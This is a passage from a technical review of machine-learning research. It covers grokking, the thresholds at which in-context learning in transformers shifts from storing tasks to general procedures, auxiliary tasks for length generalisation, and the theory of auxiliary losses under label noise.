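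Lehman and Stanley, who co-wrote the original argument, have since tried to encourage better representations during training. *Are UFOs Real?*, which they wrote with Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), trains a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations, and penalises the main network when the reconstruction is poor. This encourages activations with regular patterns. On division modulo 97, a transformer with this penalty and weight decay grokked in about one twelfth as many steps as one with weight decay alone, comparing the median runs of eight seeds. Without weight decay, the penalty reduced the number of steps to grokking more than a hundredfold.

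The step counts do not include the training of the second network. The speed-up still shows that directly penalising activations that are hard to compress can help a network generalise to unseen examples. The transformer learned only division, so the penalty produced this benefit without another task.

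## From storing many rules to learning one general rule

Compression is easiest to define when every task is a variant of the same problem. A network trained on M variants can store M separate solutions, which take up more room as M grows, or it can learn one procedure that solves any variant. The size of that procedure does not depend on M, and a network that learns it can also solve variants it was not trained on.

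Most experiments on this question use in-context learning, in which a network infers a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. The input usually doesn't include the task's name, so the network can identify the task only from the examples.

### Storing regression tasks or solving them

In linear regression, each task has d hidden coefficients, w. An example pairs a list of d random numbers, x, with an output y = w·x plus some noise, and the network has to predict the output for a new x. With M training tasks, the lowest possible training error comes from comparing the examples with M stored lists of coefficients. Each stored task gets a weight proportional to

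exp(−(the task's total squared error on the examples) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and the prediction uses the weighted average of the lists. Ridge regression needs no stored tasks. It calculates the coefficients that minimise

(total squared error on the examples) + σ² × (sum of squared coefficients),

which is the best method if the coefficients of new tasks come from a standard normal distribution.

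Suppose d is 1, σ² is 0.25, and the two stored tasks have coefficients 1 and 3. After one example with x = 1 and y = 2.5, the storing method estimates 2.96 and ridge regression estimates 2.0. If the true coefficient is 3, the storing method is much more accurate. But if the true coefficient is 2.5, a value absent from training, further examples bring the ridge estimate close to it, while the storing method settles on 3.

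Storing M tasks takes M × d numbers and a routine for comparing them with the examples, while ridge regression takes only a more complicated routine. Storing is clearly simpler for a single task, because the network can memorise d numbers and ignore the examples, but ridge regression is simpler when there are enough tasks. Storing still gives lower training error for any finite M, so a network that learns ridge regression does not fit its training tasks as well as it could.

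### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on different numbers of tasks, with eight coefficients per task and up to 16 examples per input, and compared their predictions with those of the storing method and ridge regression. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, an eight-layer network behaved like the storing method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved gradually towards those of ridge regression.

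To locate the boundary more precisely, they trained the network on more examples of each task. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, the extra examples made the network specialise in its training tasks. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, they made it behave more like ridge regression. A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks, which did not change when it was trained on four times as much data.

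They also tested tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the network did no better on these than the storing method. With 1,024 it did better, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. It also beat a version of the storing method that spreads each stored task over a small range of nearby tasks, so it was not just remembering its training tasks imprecisely.

A limit on how much the network can store does not explain the threshold well. Increasing the width or depth of the small network did raise its threshold, but widening the larger network had no effect. The stronger evidence against this explanation comes from a single 12-layer design, whose threshold was about 16,000 tasks with 8 coefficients per task, 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32. The total number of coefficients at the threshold therefore rose from about 131,000 to 2.1 million. If the threshold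 marked the point where a fixed store was full, these totals should have been similar.

Weight decay lowered the threshold, which fits the idea that penalising large weights favours learning one general rule over storing more and more separate ones. However, the networks with more weight decay also performed worse. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the basic pattern in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. Higher-dimensional problems also need more tasks in this model.

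### Unseen functions in modular arithmetic

In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) studied the same question with functions of the form z = ax + by modulo 29. There are 841 possible pairs of a and b, and each pair is a task. The input contains up to 32 triples of x, y and z, but never a or b. Six-layer transformers began to solve unseen tasks once they had trained on about 256 tasks, or 30% of the total.

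The general procedure multiplies examples by constants and adds them. If the hidden task is a = 3 and b = 5, the input (1, 2) gives 13. The input (4, 8) is four times (1, 2), so its answer is 4 × 13 = 52, which is 23 modulo 29. He et al. call this ratio matching. It works only when the new input is a multiple of an earlier one. With a second example, (0, 1) giving 5, the network can also answer for (2, 7). This input is twice the first example plus three times the second, so its answer is 2 × 13 + 3 × 5 = 41, which is 12 modulo 29. Any two examples that are not multiples of each other are enough to answer for every input.

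Networks needed at least two layers to solve unseen tasks, but the two-layer network relied on ratio matching and performed below the best possible level. Ratio matching covers only about 65% of new inputs, even with 31 random examples. The four-layer network used ratio matching when it had few examples and learned to combine examples when it had about ten, which made it almost perfect. Some attention heads in the networks that solved unseen tasks arranged the numbers in circles, in the order of the powers of 27, which suits multiplication. These patterns were less regular in networks trained on fewer tasks.

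As networks improved on unseen tasks, their accuracy on the training tasks fell. He and colleagues suggest that the networks could no longer store every task. Lack of storage space alone is unlikely to be the reason. A six-layer network of this width has about 19 million weights, while the 256 pairs of coefficients are only 512 numbers, and even the complete answer tables for those tasks have only about 215,000 entries. More probably, learning to recognise and apply so many stored tasks was too slow or too difficult for the training method.

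The general solution was not always permanent. With 256 training tasks, the six-layer network became good at unseen tasks and then lost that ability with further training. With 512 tasks, it kept the ability. The experiment also needed training data arranged so that every task was equally represented in each batch and all tasks shared the same inputs. With ordinary random batches, the networks learned none of the tasks.

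Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, repeated the set-up with four seeds per setting. Accuracy on unseen tasks was high with 256 or 512 training tasks, as long as the inputs x and y had appeared in training. When the inputs were also new, the models succeeded only with the largest number of training tasks, and their success depended on the share of inputs used for training.

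### A race between two solutions, and a limit on storage

If storage space does not explain these thresholds, the speed of learning might. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, separated the two explanations. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of 100 transition probabilities. They found two thresholds:

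| Number of training chains | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It stores the chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learns the general procedure, then replaces it with stored chains |
| Above about 7,000 | It learns the general procedure and keeps it |

The general procedure looks back through the sequence for earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed them. It requires two attention layers working together and applies to any chain. The storing solution averages information about all neighbouring pairs of states into one vector, which identifies the chain, and the last feed-forward layer turns this vector into a prediction. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector from one sequence with the vector from another, the network predicted according to the other sequence's chain.

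The lower threshold depends on which solution forms first. The general procedure takes about the same time to appear however many chains there are, but storing gets slower as the number of chains grows. Near 94 chains, some networks learned the general procedure early and others never learned it, depending on their random starts. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general procedure without changing the architecture, the lower threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of the chain directly, which makes storing easier, the threshold rose about tenfold.

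The upper threshold seems to reflect a limit on how much the network can store. In a simplified network with only the parts needed for storing, the threshold grew roughly exponentially with the size of the vector that identifies the chain, for vectors with fewer than 100 dimensions. Removing one layer from the part that reads the vector cut the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that produces it made almost no difference. So the main difficulty was turning a chain's identity into its transition probabilities.

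The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how long networks took to start storing chains. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains each network had memorised, gave about 5,000. A larger network would probably have a higher limit, so the number of tasks that keeps a small network on the general procedure may not be enough for a large one.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence for documents generated from a limited number of topics. Above a certain number of topics, the in-context solution appears first, and a solution specialised in the training topics later replaces it. The in-context solution lasts longer when there are more topics.

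### Labelled and unlabelled recurrences

Identifying the task can be the hard part even when there is little to store. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained networks to continue sequences in which each number is a weighted sum of the previous two modulo 127. With the weights (1, 1), for example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5 continues with 8. In the labelled version, a token before each number specifies the rule, which can change at every step. In the unlabelled version, each sequence follows one rule that the network must infer.

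The standard network had two layers of width 1,024. The table gives the largest number of rules that networks learned well enough to continue new sequences:

| Rules | Training | Two-layer network | Larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | All rules together | 10 | 20 |
| Unlabelled | All rules together | 2 | 3 |
| Unlabelled | One new rule at a time | 5 | 10 |

With four unlabelled rules trained together, no network succeeded, even with 12 layers or a width of 4,096. These networks fitted their training sequences but scored near chance on new ones. (One passage gives four rules as the limit for joint training, but the learning curves for four rules show only failures.)

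The curriculum in the last row began with two rules and added another whenever accuracy on new sequences reached 95%. The network continued to train on all the earlier rules. A four-layer network learned ten rules this way. Adding a rule could reduce accuracy on an earlier one, but that accuracy then recovered.

Capacity cannot explain the failure at four rules. Chen and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer by hand that stores a list of rules, checks which of them fit the recent numbers, and applies one that does. Their formula requires a width of 16 and at most 3,012 units in each feed-forward layer for four rules, and a width of 28 and at most 7,530 units for ten. The standard network has a width of 1,024 and 8,192 units per layer, enough for the ten-rule solution, although the construction uses a slightly simpler design without normalisation. As in Both and colleagues' experiments,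 training did not find a solution that existed, and an easier starting point helped.

Training on a second rule could help or hurt a network's learning of the first, depending on how much data it had for each. A network trained on 30% of the examples for one rule learned it, but failed when Chen and colleagues added 5% of the examples for another. In another case, a network could not learn a rule from 30% of its examples alone, but could when it also trained on 50% of the examples for a second rule. Most of these results come from one seed, but Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with four seeds and again found that the effect could change direction as the amount of data grew.

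A small amount of data from another rule may disturb training without being enough for the model to learn that rule. This would explain the negative transfer at 5%, but Chen and colleagues did not test it directly.

These experiments are more about storing rules than about learning a general procedure. A general procedure exists that would work for any of the 16,129 possible rules, because four consecutive numbers usually give two equations that determine the two weights. But the networks trained on at most 20 rules, and the tests used new sequences from those rules. That may have been far too few rules to favour learning the general procedure.

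### Measured size and inferred size

Most of these studies infer what a network has learned from its behaviour and do not measure the size of the solution. Raventós and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with those of the two methods. They also found that small networks trained on about 8,000 tasks or more could be blended with networks trained on an unlimited supply of tasks without much increase in training loss. This suggests that the solutions are similar, but does not measure how complex they are. Two studies, by He and colleagues and by Gibson and colleagues, looked inside the networks and so give better evidence that the networks use a particular procedure. Gibson and colleagues also measured how many chains a simplified network could store, but not how small a network could be and still learn the general procedure.

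A network's accurate predictions can be misleading about which rule it has learned. Chen and colleagues trained networks on sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous three. Such sequences also follow a two-term rule, which doubles the last number and subtracts the one four places back. The networks learned the two-term rule, although it cannot predict the first number they must predict, because it needs four earlier ones. At later positions both rules give the same answers on these sequences, so accuracy could not have shown which one the networks used. Chen and colleagues found out by giving the networks random numbers that followed neither rule and working out which formula matched their predictions.

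Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch between storing many rules and using one general procedure as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Their model closely predicts transformers' outputs in three settings, including linear regression, using three fitted parameters and no access to the weights. The role of complexity is therefore an assumption, which the accurate predictions support without showing how complex the trained networks were.

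Carroll and colleagues estimated the complexity of the trained networks with the local learning coefficient (LLC). Networks trained on up to 128 regression tasks ended up storing them, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found far higher thresholds, even though their eight-layer network was smaller. The two studies used different training recipes and defined the threshold differently, so neither threshold is a general property of regression.

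With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks approached ridge regression early in training and later moved towards storing. Carroll and colleagues explain this with a formula from Bayesian statistics, in which the preferred solution after n examples is the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + LLC × log n.

Because n grows faster than log n, a more accurate but more complex solution can replace a simpler one as the better choice as the number of examples n increases. If storing many rules lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises the LLC by 50, it becomes the better choice after about 54,000 examples. If it lowers the loss by only 0.001, the switch comes after about 670,000. Adding tasks reduces the advantage of storing, so it should delay the switch.

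The LLC estimates are consistent with part of this account. With few tasks, the networks that stored them had a lower LLC than the network that learned ridge regression. As the number of tasks grew, the storing networks' LLC rose above that of the ridge regression network, at about the point where networks first approached ridge regression temporarily. The general procedure was therefore simpler than storing many tasks but more complex than storing a few, so adding tasks compressed the solution only relative to storing all of them.

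The formula predicts that storing should always replace ridge regression eventually, but above 362 tasks the networks kept using ridge regression until training ended. The LLC also unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, even though each additional task adds eight coefficients to store. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks only approximated the storing method, in which case their LLC would underestimate the complexity of storing every task exactly.

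## Auxiliary tasks that carry generalisation to longer or harder inputs

Small transformers often fail on inputs longer than those they trained on, such as ten-digit sums after training on five-digit ones. Part of the problem is how they represent position. If a network learns a separate vector for each position, training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest training input. Rotary position encoding avoids this by rotating the query and key vectors by an angle that grows with position, so that position affects attention only through the distance between tokens. The network may still learn a procedure that works only on short inputs.

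A network that adds 16-digit numbers perfectly may still fail at 17 digits, so the solution set of a task with short inputs contains both networks that extend to longer inputs and networks that don't. An added task could remove some of the failing networks from the set or make training less likely to produce one.

### Sorting with a task about the next number

Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, trained transformers to sort lists of up to 20 numbers between 1 and 100. The transformers sorted new lists of that length perfectly, but got fewer than 1% of lists of 100 numbers right. Neither 160 times as much training data nor six times as many layers raised this figure above 1%.

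They then added a "successor" task, in which the network receives a list and one of its numbers and must output the next number in sorted order. For the list 5, 3, 1, 4, 2 and the number 4, the answer is 5. The two tasks used separate heads on a shared trunk. With 160 million examples split equally between the tasks, accuracy on lists of 100 rose to 52.4%. It rose to 92.6% when a tenth of the training lists contained many repeated numbers. A network trained only on sorting stayed near zero with the same change.

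Extra data can't explain the gain, because the jointly trained network had half as many sorting examples and no list longer than 20. The successor task probably made a useful procedure easier to learn. A network that writes a sorted list one number at a time has to find the successor of the number it has just written. On short lists it may get the right answer in other ways, such as by using its position in the output, but the successor task doesn't provide that clue.

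Other auxiliary tasks that seem just as relevant helped little or hurt. Sorting a list with repeats requires writing each number the right number of times, but a task about which of two numbers occurs less often made performance on long lists worse than it was with no auxiliary task. A task about completing a run of identical numbers helped only slightly.

Awasthi and Gupta did not test whether the successor task compressed the solution. In the trained networks they examined, the vectors for different numbers were nearly perpendicular, and the input and output vectors together spanned 206 of the 1,024 dimensions. A single dimension would be enough to store the order of the numbers, so this representation is far from compact.

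### Borrowing length from a related task

The successor task had no longer inputs than sorting did. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, instead trained a main task on short inputs together with related tasks on longer ones. They used transformers with six layers of width 384 and rotary position encoding, and these groups of tasks:

| Main task | Training length | Auxiliary tasks | Training length |
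|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 digits | Addition without carries, and carries only | 32 digits |
| Addition | 16 digits | Subtraction | 32 digits |
| Addition | 8 digits | Multiplication by a three-digit number, with written steps | 16 digits |
| Copying a string | 16 characters | Finding the character after each occurrence of a substring | 32 characters |
| Reversing a string and swapping upper and lower case | 16 characters | Reversing only, and swapping case only | 32 characters |
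| Tracing a depth-first search of a maze | 32 nodes | Finding the shortest path | 64 nodes |

The network writes numbers with the last digit first, so carries move in the direction of writing. For 58 + 67 it reads 85 and 76 and should write 521, which is 125 reversed. The task without carries adds each pair of digits separately and gives 510. The carry task marks where a carry arrives and gives 011. Adding these digit by digit gives 521, so a network that can do both auxiliary tasks has nearly everything it needs for addition. The same was true of one of Furuta and colleagues' polynomial mixtures, in which the hard task was the average of the two easy ones.

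When Cai and colleagues trained the main tasks alone, accuracy collapsed beyond the training length. With the auxiliary tasks, the main task generalised in the best runs to roughly the length of the auxiliary tasks. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of accuracies. Transfer between the maze tasks went both ways, as finding the shortest path also extended to larger mazes when the network learned to trace longer searches.

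Accuracy stayed low on addition with more than 32 digits, lengths that neither the main task nor the auxiliary tasks had covered. The network therefore extended addition only to lengths covered by the auxiliary tasks, and did not learn a procedure that works at any length.

For the two groups with two auxiliary tasks, Cai and colleagues also trained the main task with just one auxiliary task at a time. The main task always did worse on long inputs with one than with both. Addition without carries helped more than the carry task, and reversing helped more than swapping case. The string result makes sense because swapping a letter's case does not depend on its position, while reversing a longer string requires attending to positions that are further away.

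### Longer inputs alone are not enough

The benefit of an auxiliary task depended on its content, not only on exposure to longer inputs. Cai and colleagues tested this by training addition together with a task in the same format that only copies the first number, and string copying together with string reversal. Neither pairing made the main task generalise to longer inputs. The networks also saw fewer main-task examples than in single-task training, because each training step drew a task at random from the group. The benefit probably comes from a feature or procedure that both tasks can use.

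The useful difference in length was also limited. Cai and colleagues varied the training lengths of addition and its two auxiliary tasks between 4 and 256 digits. The average gap in accuracy between the main and auxiliary tasks was smallest when the auxiliary length was between half and twice the main length. A small gap is trivial when the lengths are equal, and the main task has no length to gain from shorter auxiliary inputs, so the useful range is between one and two times the main length. They suggest that with a larger difference in length, the network learns that the main task is always short.

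Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, found no such transfer between two tasks on the same inputs. Their networks had about one million parameters and read sequences of correctly nested brackets. The first task was to write the opening brackets on the path to the most deeply nested pair. The second was to find the largest group of empty pairs directly inside the same outer pair. They left certain depths out of the first task's training data and certain group sizes out of the second's. Because they did this separately for each task, a depth missing from the first task's training data still appeared in the second's.

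They hoped that each task would help the network with the structures missing from the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on those missing structures, averaged over ten seeds. In the last two columns, the network also learned to write out intermediate steps:

| Values left out | Task | Alone | With the other task | Alone, with steps | With the other task and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
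| Even | Deepest path | 98.5 | 62.7 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Even | Largest group | 88.4 | 74.4 | 97.7 | 94.5 |
| Middle | Deepest path | 80.5 | 80.7 | 98.0 | 92.7 |
| Middle | Largest group | 85.8 | 60.5 | 97.1 | 94.8 |
| High | Deepest path | 50.9 | 46.6 | 66.7 | 43.0 |
| High | Largest group | 23.9 | 17.7 | 62.2 | 60.5 |

The only increase is 0.2 points, far less than the spread between seeds, and several of the falls are large. The comparison isn't exact, because the joint experiment selected sentences by depth and group size at once and so used a different set of test sentences. The networks were also close to the limit of what they could learn, which makes negative transfer more likely. Still, training on deeply nested sentences in one task did not enable the network to handle them in the other. Perhaps the two tasks have too little in common, since finding the deepest pair and counting neighbours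 require different computations. Writing out intermediate steps prevented most of the harm when the missing values were even or in the middle of the range.

### Shared attention heads

Cai and colleagues also looked for evidence that the main and auxiliary tasks use the same parts of the network. They replaced the output of each of the 36 attention heads in turn with its average over a batch of inputs and recorded how much accuracy each task lost. If two tasks lose accuracy when the same heads are replaced, they probably rely on the same computation.

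They repeated the test at many points during training. For related tasks, the two sets of losses were usually more alike at the points where the main task came closer to matching the auxiliary task on long inputs. There was no such relationship for addition and the unrelated copying task. A simpler measure, the difference between the two tasks' attention patterns, gave the same result for arithmetic but not for strings.

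This is only correlational evidence for a shared procedure. Removing a head can't lower a task's accuracy by more than the accuracy it started with, so two tasks may show similar drops partly because they started with similar accuracy. A stronger test would prevent the tasks from sharing heads and check whether the gain on long inputs disappears.

Cai and colleagues did not measure compression. Sharing heads could in principle let a smaller network learn both tasks, but all the networks they trained from scratch were the same size.

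### Why some random starts succeed and others fail

The results also varied a lot between seeds. The five runs for each group used the same data and differed only in their initial weights, but some generalised to longer inputs on the main task and others did not. Accuracy also fluctuated within runs. In the addition group, accuracy on up to 16 digits rose quickly and stayed high, while accuracy on 17 to 32 digits kept rising and falling.

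The training loss does not include additions in this longer range, so training does not correct the network's errors on them. The auxiliary tasks make networks that succeed on long additions more likely, but the joint solution set still contains networks that fail, and training can move between the two kinds without changing the loss.

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) shows that transformers with the same training can differ in whether they generalise to longer inputs. Some learned to sort in a single stage, and others learned a two-stage method that uses more than one layer. Only the two-stage networks could sort longer lists. In transformers with four layers, every seed that used more than one layer succeeded, and the initial weights influenced how many layers the network used. The single-stage solution is arguably more compact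 because it occupies fewer layers, so a preference for small solutions could work against length generalisation.

### Predicting the intermediate states of a program

Inputs can also be harder because they require more steps. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) trained transformers of about 11 million parameters on two kinds of short program. One folds a sheet of paper several times and punches a hole through it, and the network has to list the original cells that now have holes. The other shifts the rows and columns of a grid, and the network has to say where certain labels end up. The training programs had one to four steps and the test programs had five to eight.

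The auxiliary task was to predict the exact state after each step, such as the number of layers of paper at each point. Gokul and Meher trained networks with and without this task, using either absolute positions, which give each position its own code, or rotary position encoding. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers on the longer programs, averaged over three seeds:

| Network | Folding | Grid shifts |
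|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Absolute positions and state prediction | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Rotary positions | 65.1 | 57.5 |
| Rotary positions and state prediction | 66.7 | 59.8 |

Nearly all of the success on longer programs came from the position encoding, although the abstract attributes it to state prediction. Predicting states added about two points with rotary positions and made no clear difference without them. Further runs on folding, with a smaller training budget, suggest that the benefit depends on the size of the network. State prediction added nothing at 3.5 million parameters and 0.4 points at 11.2 million, but 8.2 points at 26 million, where it helped in all five seeds. The auxiliary task therefore did not make up for a lack of capacity, and may have needed spare capacity to be useful.

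To test whether the content of the auxiliary task mattered, Gokul and Meher replaced the true states with random, shuffled or scrambled ones. On larger grids with more steps, these controls scored at most 5.2%, compared with 22.5% for the full method. But the controls used absolute position encodings, while the full method used rotary ones. Predicting the true states with absolute encodings scored 3.8%, within the range of the controls. The experiment therefore can't show that the true states were necessary.

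Unlike most studies of auxiliary tasks and harder inputs, Gokul and Meher measured compression. Before training, they registered the prediction that state prediction would make the network's representation more compact. The opposite happened on most measures. The participation ratio of the final layer rose from 10.4 to 14.3, and the number of directions needed for 90% of the variance rose from 19 to 26. One estimator of intrinsic dimension did fall, from 12.2 to 10.1. These figures come from one seed, and probably from networks with absolute positions, which could hardly solve the longer programs. An increase is not surprising, because the final representation has to contain the intermediate states as well as the answer.

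Changing the architecture can achieve more than any of these auxiliary tasks. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), tiny transformers trained only on problems nested one or two levels deep solved every test problem between 3 and 30 levels deep. The problems were modular arithmetic, Boolean logic and ListOps, the nested list operations that Both and colleagues used. Each network started from random weights. Training did use a simple curriculum, in which each pass through the data began with the one-level problems.

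### An easier answer to the same question

Researchers can make a hard task easier during training, instead of adding longer inputs, and hope that the network still learns the hard version. One example is modular addition of many numbers, where the running total wraps around the modulus more often as more numbers are added. Kikuchi and colleagues report that plain training on large problems never begins to make progress.

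Wrap-around makes learning hard because using only some of the inputs doesn't improve the network's score, as with the parity of three numbers. Kikuchi and colleagues keep the inputs between 0 and q − 1 but sometimes ask for the sum modulo Kq, where K is a whole number such as 4. When K is 4, each input the network hasn't yet learned to use can shift the answer by at most a quarter of the possible range, so a network that uses most of the inputs already scores better than one that uses none.

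During training, each example uses the larger modulus with probability r and the ordinary one otherwise. Kikuchi and colleagues chose K between 4 and 9 and r between 0.1 and 0.4 by trial on a small dataset. The inputs are uniformly random in both training and testing, so the network is tested on the kind of input it trained on.

The earlier method of adding zeros also reduces the number of wraps, but its training inputs differ from the test inputs, which rarely contain a zero when q is large. Kikuchi and colleagues prove that a network with a training loss of δ and an average loss of ε on inputs without zeros has a test loss that exceeds its training loss by at least

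ε(1 − 1/q)ᴺ − δ,

where N is the number of numbers in the sum. For N = 32 and q = 113, the factor in brackets, raised to the power N, is 0.75. The bound is less serious than it looks, because the zero-filling method still trains on some full inputs. According to its formula, about 7% of training inputs with N = 64 have no added zeros, so a network with a low training loss cannot do very badly on them.

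The largest modulus they tested was 974,269. At that size they counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the modulus on either side of the true one, so guessing would score about 10%. These are the percentages of correct answers in their results table:

| Numbers in the sum | Larger modulus, 1 million examples | Added zeros, 1 million | Added zeros, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 99.9 |
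| 32 | 97.8 | 79.9 | 99.5 |
| 64 | 97.8 | 55.8 | 98.5 |
| 128 | 97.0 | 9.5 | 93.9 |

The abstract reports 97.0% against 9.5% for sums of 64 numbers with 100,000 examples. The table and the body of the paper give those figures for sums of 128 numbers with a million examples. For 64 numbers, the result is 97.8% against 55.8%, still a large gain from the same number of examples.

In the large experiments, the network receives each number as an angle on a circle. The new method adds a second angle based on the larger modulus, so part of its gain could come from this extra input. The experiments with ordinary tokens have no extra angle, and the larger modulus still did better. For sums of 16 numbers modulo 97, it reached 81.9% with a million examples, compared with 1.1% for added zeros.

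The main experiments also trained without dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training. For sums of eight numbers modulo 97, the method with added zeros reached 98.5% accuracy in its best configuration, which used dropout. The method with the larger modulus reached at most 92.5%, and dropout lowered its accuracy in every configuration. So the larger modulus is more dependable across settings, but at this size it isn't always better.

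The number of wraps does not fully explain the gain either. The total of 64 numbers wraps 32 times on average. The values Kikuchi and colleagues chose for the largest modulus, K = 4 and r = 0.2, lower the average across both kinds of example to 27.2, while adding zeros lowers it to about 21. By this measure, adding zeros made the training task easier, yet it was the less successful method. The partial credit that the larger modulus gives on full inputs may matter more than the average number of wraps.

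This auxiliary task does not extend the network to longer sums, since Kikuchi and colleagues trained and tested it on sums of the same length. It makes the solution easier to learn, partly because its labels carry slightly more information (two extra bits per example when K is 4).

### Chess moves in much larger models

Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, tested auxiliary tasks on pretrained language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The main task was to choose the best move in a chess position. The auxiliary tasks were to predict the board after a move and to give a legal move.

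With 100,000 main-task examples written as board diagrams, the 14-billion-parameter model found the best move in 20.6% of positions. Adding 200,000 auxiliary examples raised this to 22.6%, about the same as the 22.2% reached by adding 200,000 more main-task examples instead. Auxiliary tasks that required only handling the text of the board or counting pieces helped less.

The researchers also tested the models on a notation that was absent from their training examples. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on diagrams with the auxiliary tasks scored 20.2% on positions in a compact one-line notation, compared with 19.4% without them. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the one-line notation, adding the auxiliary tasks raised accuracy on that notation from 17.2% to 18.5% but lowered accuracy on diagrams from 15.2% to 7.7%.

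## How an added task changes the course of training

An auxiliary task can lower the main task's error even if the best solution and the size of the network stay the same. It can do this by changing how long the weights take to get near a solution, or how much they fluctuate once they are there.

### Averaging out noisy labels

Milanesio and colleagues study the wandering by training a student network to reproduce the labels produced by a teacher network of the same shape. Each network has one hidden layer and two outputs, one for the main task and one for the auxiliary task. The student learns by online gradient descent, updating its weights once per step on a new random input with independent noise on its two labels. Its output weights match the teacher's from the start, so it only has to learn the hidden weights.

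The teacher's hidden weights give zero error on both tasks, so the auxiliary task does not move the best solution. But the student never quite settles there, because every noisy label pushes its weights off course and the learning rate stays constant. In a linear student, whose hidden units pass on their inputs unchanged, the error without an auxiliary task levels off at about

E₀ = μσ²‖v‖²/2,

where μ is the learning rate, σ² the variance of the label noise and ‖v‖ the length of the main task's output weights. With μ = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and ‖v‖ = 2, that is 0.0002.

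Now add the auxiliary task's loss with a weight of β, keeping the weight of the main loss at 1. If both tasks' output weights have the same length, the main error becomes

E₀ × [1 − ρ²β(1 − β)/(1 + β)],

where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two sets of output weights. When ρ is 0, the auxiliary task has no effect on the main one, even though the two share all their hidden weights. When ρ is not 0, the auxiliary task helps if β is between 0 and 1 and hurts if β is above 1.

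The best β maximises β(1 − β)/(1 + β). The derivative is zero when 1 − 2β − β² = 0, so β = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, whatever the value of ρ. The fraction then equals (√2 − 1)², so the error falls by about 17% when ρ is 1 and about 4% when ρ is 0.5.

The case ρ = 1 shows where the gain comes from. The two tasks are then the same function with independent noise, so the auxiliary label is a second measurement of the same quantity. Training on both is equivalent to training on one task with a learning rate of μ(1 + β) and a noise variance of σ²(1 + β²)/(1 + β)². The error is proportional to the product of the two:

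| Auxiliary weight β | Learning rate, relative to β = 0 | Noise variance, relative to β = 0 | Main error, relative to β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.56 | 1.67 |

With equal weights the noise variance halves, but the steps are twice as large, and the two effects cancel.

A single-task network could also reach an error of 0.83 with a 17% lower learning rate, but it would then approach the solution more slowly, while the joint network approaches it 1.41 times as fast as before. If the learning rate shrinks towards zero at the end of training, as it often does in practice, the wandering disappears in both networks, and so does this advantage.

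### How the weighting can mislead

Researchers often make the two loss weights add up to 1, so the main task gets 1 − β. The main error is then E₀ × [1 − β − ρ²β(1 − 2β)]. With β = 0.5 the error halves, whatever the value of ρ. Even an unrelated task appears to help, because halving the weight of the main loss halves its learning rate. For ρ below about 0.58, the error is lowest as β approaches 1, where the main task has almost no weight and learns extremely slowly. An experiment that weights its losses this way needs a single-task baseline with a tuned learning rate.

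The gain also depends on how noisy the auxiliary labels are. If their noise has half the standard deviation of the main task's, the best β is about 1.24 and the largest possible gain is 38%. If the noise has twice the standard deviation, the best β is 0.12 and the largest possible gain is 6%. Two auxiliary tasks give twice the gain of one if they are uncorrelated with each other and equally correlated with the main task. However, two perpendicular vectors can't both have a cosine similarity above 0.71 with a third, so the largest possible gain is still 17%.

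The gain requires noisy labels, since E₀ is zero when σ is zero. Modular arithmetic has exact labels, so this mechanism can't explain why Furuta and colleagues' polynomial mixtures needed less training data.

### Nonlinear units and unlucky starts

For nonlinear hidden units, Milanesio and colleagues work out how far the weights wander by balancing the pull of the loss towards the teacher's weights against the push from the label noise. With β as the weight of the auxiliary loss again and 1 as the weight of the main loss, they find that

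main error + β × auxiliary error = E₀(1 + β²)

for any activation function, provided that the learning rate is small and the two sets of output weights have the same length. The right-hand side does not depend on ρ. For a given β, a closer relationship between the tasks therefore lowers the main error only by raising the auxiliary error.

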